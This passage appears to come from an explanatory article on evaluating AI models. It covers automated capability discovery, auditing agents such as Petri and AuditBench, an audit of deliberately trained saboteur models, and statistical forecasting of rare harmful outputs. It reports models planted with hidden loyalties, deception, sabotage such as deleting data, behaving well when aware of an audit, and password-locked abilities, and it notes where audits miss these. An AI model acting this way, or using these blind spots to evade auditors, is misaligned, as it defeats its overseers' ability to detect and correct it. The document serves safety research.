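The recorded success rates also varied widely by subject. GPT-4o succeeded on 100% of tasks about legal texts but only 55% of those in advanced mathematics. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because a program can check a sum but cannot judge the quality of a contract.

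### The surprises ACD found

Many of the surprises were failures at simple tasks. When told to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. It also left out "cat" when it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat".

Some of the surprising successes are less convincing. Lu and colleagues highlight a logic riddle with 17 clues that they could not find online. But the riddle printed in their appendix has 15 clues and closely matches a famous puzzle from 1962, which GPT-4o may have seen in training. In another task they list, GPT-4o described a solid object from three views. The views suggest a block with a pyramid on top, but GPT-4o described only a pyramid 3 units high, then gave the whole object's height as 5 units.

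ACD could not reliably pick out surprising results by itself. Crowd workers marked about 37% of tasks as surprising, too many to be useful, and a model's choices often differed from the researchers'. Lu and colleagues therefore chose the examples by hand. Evaluators could still overlook an important ability that ACD had found among thousands of results.

### What the scientist leaves out

The choice of which model acted as the scientist strongly affected the search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed more unusual tasks than GPT-4o did, such as inventing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues recommend using several models as scientists.

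Running the same scientist again may add much less. Three shorter GPT-4o runs that differed only in random seed produced similar sets of tasks. Lu and colleagues present this as a sign that the method is stable, but it also suggests that further runs with GPT-4o would keep missing the same abilities, much as red teams with shared assumptions do.

None of the 25 categories from the first run was about weapons or cyberattacks. Each task also involved only text and a single reply, so ACD in this form could not have found the abilities that let agents leave their test environments in 2026. The scientist model could write tasks for agents with tools, but if it were trained to refuse dangerous requests, it might avoid proposing the tasks evaluators most need.

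The number of tasks found doesn't show how many abilities ACD missed. To measure that, researchers could plant an obscure ability in a subject model and see whether ACD finds it, with an unaltered copy as a control.

### Auditing agents and planted behaviours

Researchers have run tests of this kind on automated auditing agents, which question a model to find out whether it has a hidden behaviour. These tests involve propensities, such as flattering users or sabotaging work, so their detection rates may not apply to hidden capabilities. Flattery may show up in ordinary conversation, but an auditor may never see that a model can break into a network unless someone gives the model a network to attack.

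The agents grew out of an exercise in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which teams of researchers investigated a model without knowing what objective the company had trained into it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* then tested AI agents on similar work. One agent solved the exercise in 13% of its attempts, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is wide, from about 35% to 93%.

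Anthropic later released a similar tool, *Petri*, which starts from written instructions that describe situations to try. Anthropic reports that the tool brought out deception and cooperation with misuse when run on 14 leading models. Nobody had planted those behaviours, so the results show that the tool can find problems but not what share it finds.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with known answers in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

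| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries of Petri's results | 30.9% |
| Conversation and text completion, with openings written by the agent | about 35% |
| Conversation and text completion, with varied openings written by another model | 58.0% |
| Conversation and "honesty steering" of the model's internal state | 22.3% |

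Text completion, in which the model continues raw text instead of replying to a user, helped only when another model supplied varied openings. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often underused a tool, failed to separate useful evidence from noise, or saw the evidence but didn't reach the right hypothesis. Better tools alone may therefore not help an agent that keeps asking the same kind of question.

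The best result also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Half the models had learned it from documents that described it, and the agent identified the behaviour in about 85% of runs on these. The other half had learned it from example conversations. The overall rate of 58% implies a rate of only about 31% on this second group. Evaluators don't know which group a behaviour that arose naturally would resemble.

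Petri made it possible to try many situations automatically, but people chose its starting instructions, which influenced what the agent found. Many of these instructions described opportunities for serious sabotage. When the agent had Petri's results, it found models' excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found a hidden behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without them.

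AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms. Every model in it had a planted behaviour, and an agent that must make ten guesses will also make ten about a harmless model. An evaluator who followed up on all ten might spend most of her time on behaviours that don't exist.

### An audit with harmless models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to review the results.

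The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence got lost among thousands of transcripts. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for bad behaviour and the rest average 3, the overall average is only 3.07, much like a harmless model's score.

The researcher identified all five models correctly by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. He did much better than the blue team in the UK auditing game, which suspected all three harmless models.

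However, these saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and some stated their aims in their written reasoning. Two harmless models are also too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly accuses half of all harmless models would still have a 25% chance of accusing neither.

A model that recognises it is being audited might behave well until the audit ends. In January 2026, Anthropic announced a new version of Petri with more realistic tests to reduce this problem. Anthropic has also cautioned that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

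### Forecasting rare behaviour

An audit of 2,100 conversations will probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in a million, but a widely used model may receive billions of queries a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to predict such behaviour from a few hundred or a few thousand queries.

An ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved in response to a query. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that it will misbehave, which they call the query's elicitation probability, *p*. If a model refuses a question 9,999 times in 10,000 and answers it once, *p* is 0.0001. The model would almost certainly pass a single test with this question, but the question is still more dangerous than one with a *p* of one in a billion.

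Much of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest *p*. A larger set of queries will usually include a worse one, so the method has to predict how quickly the highest *p* rises with the number of queries, *n*. It starts by converting each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p* but has no upper limit. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a score above *x* is:

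S(*x*) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(*x* − μ)/β))

Here μ sets the position of the distribution and β its spread. For very high scores, e^(−(*x* − μ)/β) is tiny. Since 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is tiny, the logarithm of S becomes a straight line:

log S(*x*) ≈ −(*x* − μ)/β

One query in *n* should score above the level where S equals 1/*n*. At that level log S is −log *n*, so the score is:

ψ(*n*) ≈ μ + β log *n*

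Each tenfold increase in queries therefore adds the same amount to the highest score. The top scores still follow the straight line when the scores as a whole don't follow a Gumbel distribution, as long as their maxima do.

Converting the score back into a probability gives a power law:

−log *p*(*n*) ≈ e^(−μ) × *n*^(−β)

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. They chose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with how regularly models' prediction errors fall during training. The theory doesn't prove that it is the right type of distribution, so the method's accuracy has to be checked against data.

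### A worked forecast

Suppose the highest *p* is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The score then rises by about 0.41, from −2.63 to −2.22. Adding the same amount for each further tenfold increase in queries gives the last two rows of the table.

| Queries | −log *p* | Score ψ | Highest *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.82 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
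| 10,000 | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Under the power law, −log *p* falls by a third at each step, so *p* rises by a smaller factor each time. It rises a hundredfold between the first two rows. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 1% at 10,000 queries and 100% at 100,000.

Small changes in the data can change the forecast a lot. If the highest *p* among the 1,000 queries were twice as high, the forecast for 100,000 would be 3.9% instead of 1.7%, and if it were half as high, 0.6%. This example uses only two points, but a line through the ten highest scores can also shift considerably from one set of queries to another.

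### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast results for much larger sets, and compared the Gumbel method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They separately forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions.

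The table converts their average errors into multiples. An error of 10 times means a typical forecast was 10 times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, Gumbel method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest *p* for a specific harmful sentence | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries with *p* above a chosen level | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 20 times | 300 times |
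| Highest *p* for a misaligned choice | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

A 50-fold error is large, although the probabilities in that experiment were often so small that the absolute error was below 2 percentage points. Forecasts of the highest *p* were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it was less likely to give false reassurance but more likely to overestimate the danger.

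In forecasts for 10,000 queries, testing with 1,000 queries instead of 100 reduced the typical error from a factor of about 140 to about 20.

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence, because a model can calculate this without writing any answers. But a real attacker would accept the same information in other words, so in a smaller experiment they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts of the highest *p* were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for the assumption that the worst query in the test would remain the worst. These forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries, and an answer can contain the right term without being useful.

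The method can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used it to predict whether many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one would produce the more dangerous query. The prediction was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

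### Where extrapolation stops working

The forecasts assume that the test queries resemble real use, as does Li and colleagues' basic method for bounding undiscovered failures. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when attackers or ordinary users change their approach. Their forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test, far short of the millionfold increase from 1,000 queries to a billion.

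A forecast could fail on a password-locked model even if only the number of queries changes. Without the password, every query might have a tiny *p*, and the highest scores might lie on a straight line. If one query in a million contained the password, its *p* could be close to 100%, and nothing in a test of 1,000 queries would have predicted it.

Evaluators must also choose a behaviour before they can measure how likely it is. In the chemistry and biology experiments, they already knew what a dangerous answer would look like. Much of what they measured was how often the model's refusals would fail, which is different from finding an ability they hadn't considered.

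ACD could suggest behaviours to forecast, but its judge's errors would matter much more in that role. Suppose the judge wrongly reports a behaviour in one of every 1,000 harmless answers. Every query will appear to produce the behaviour at least about 0.1% of the time, even if the true rate is one in a million, and a forecast based on the highest estimated rates will mostly extrapolate the judge's mistakes.
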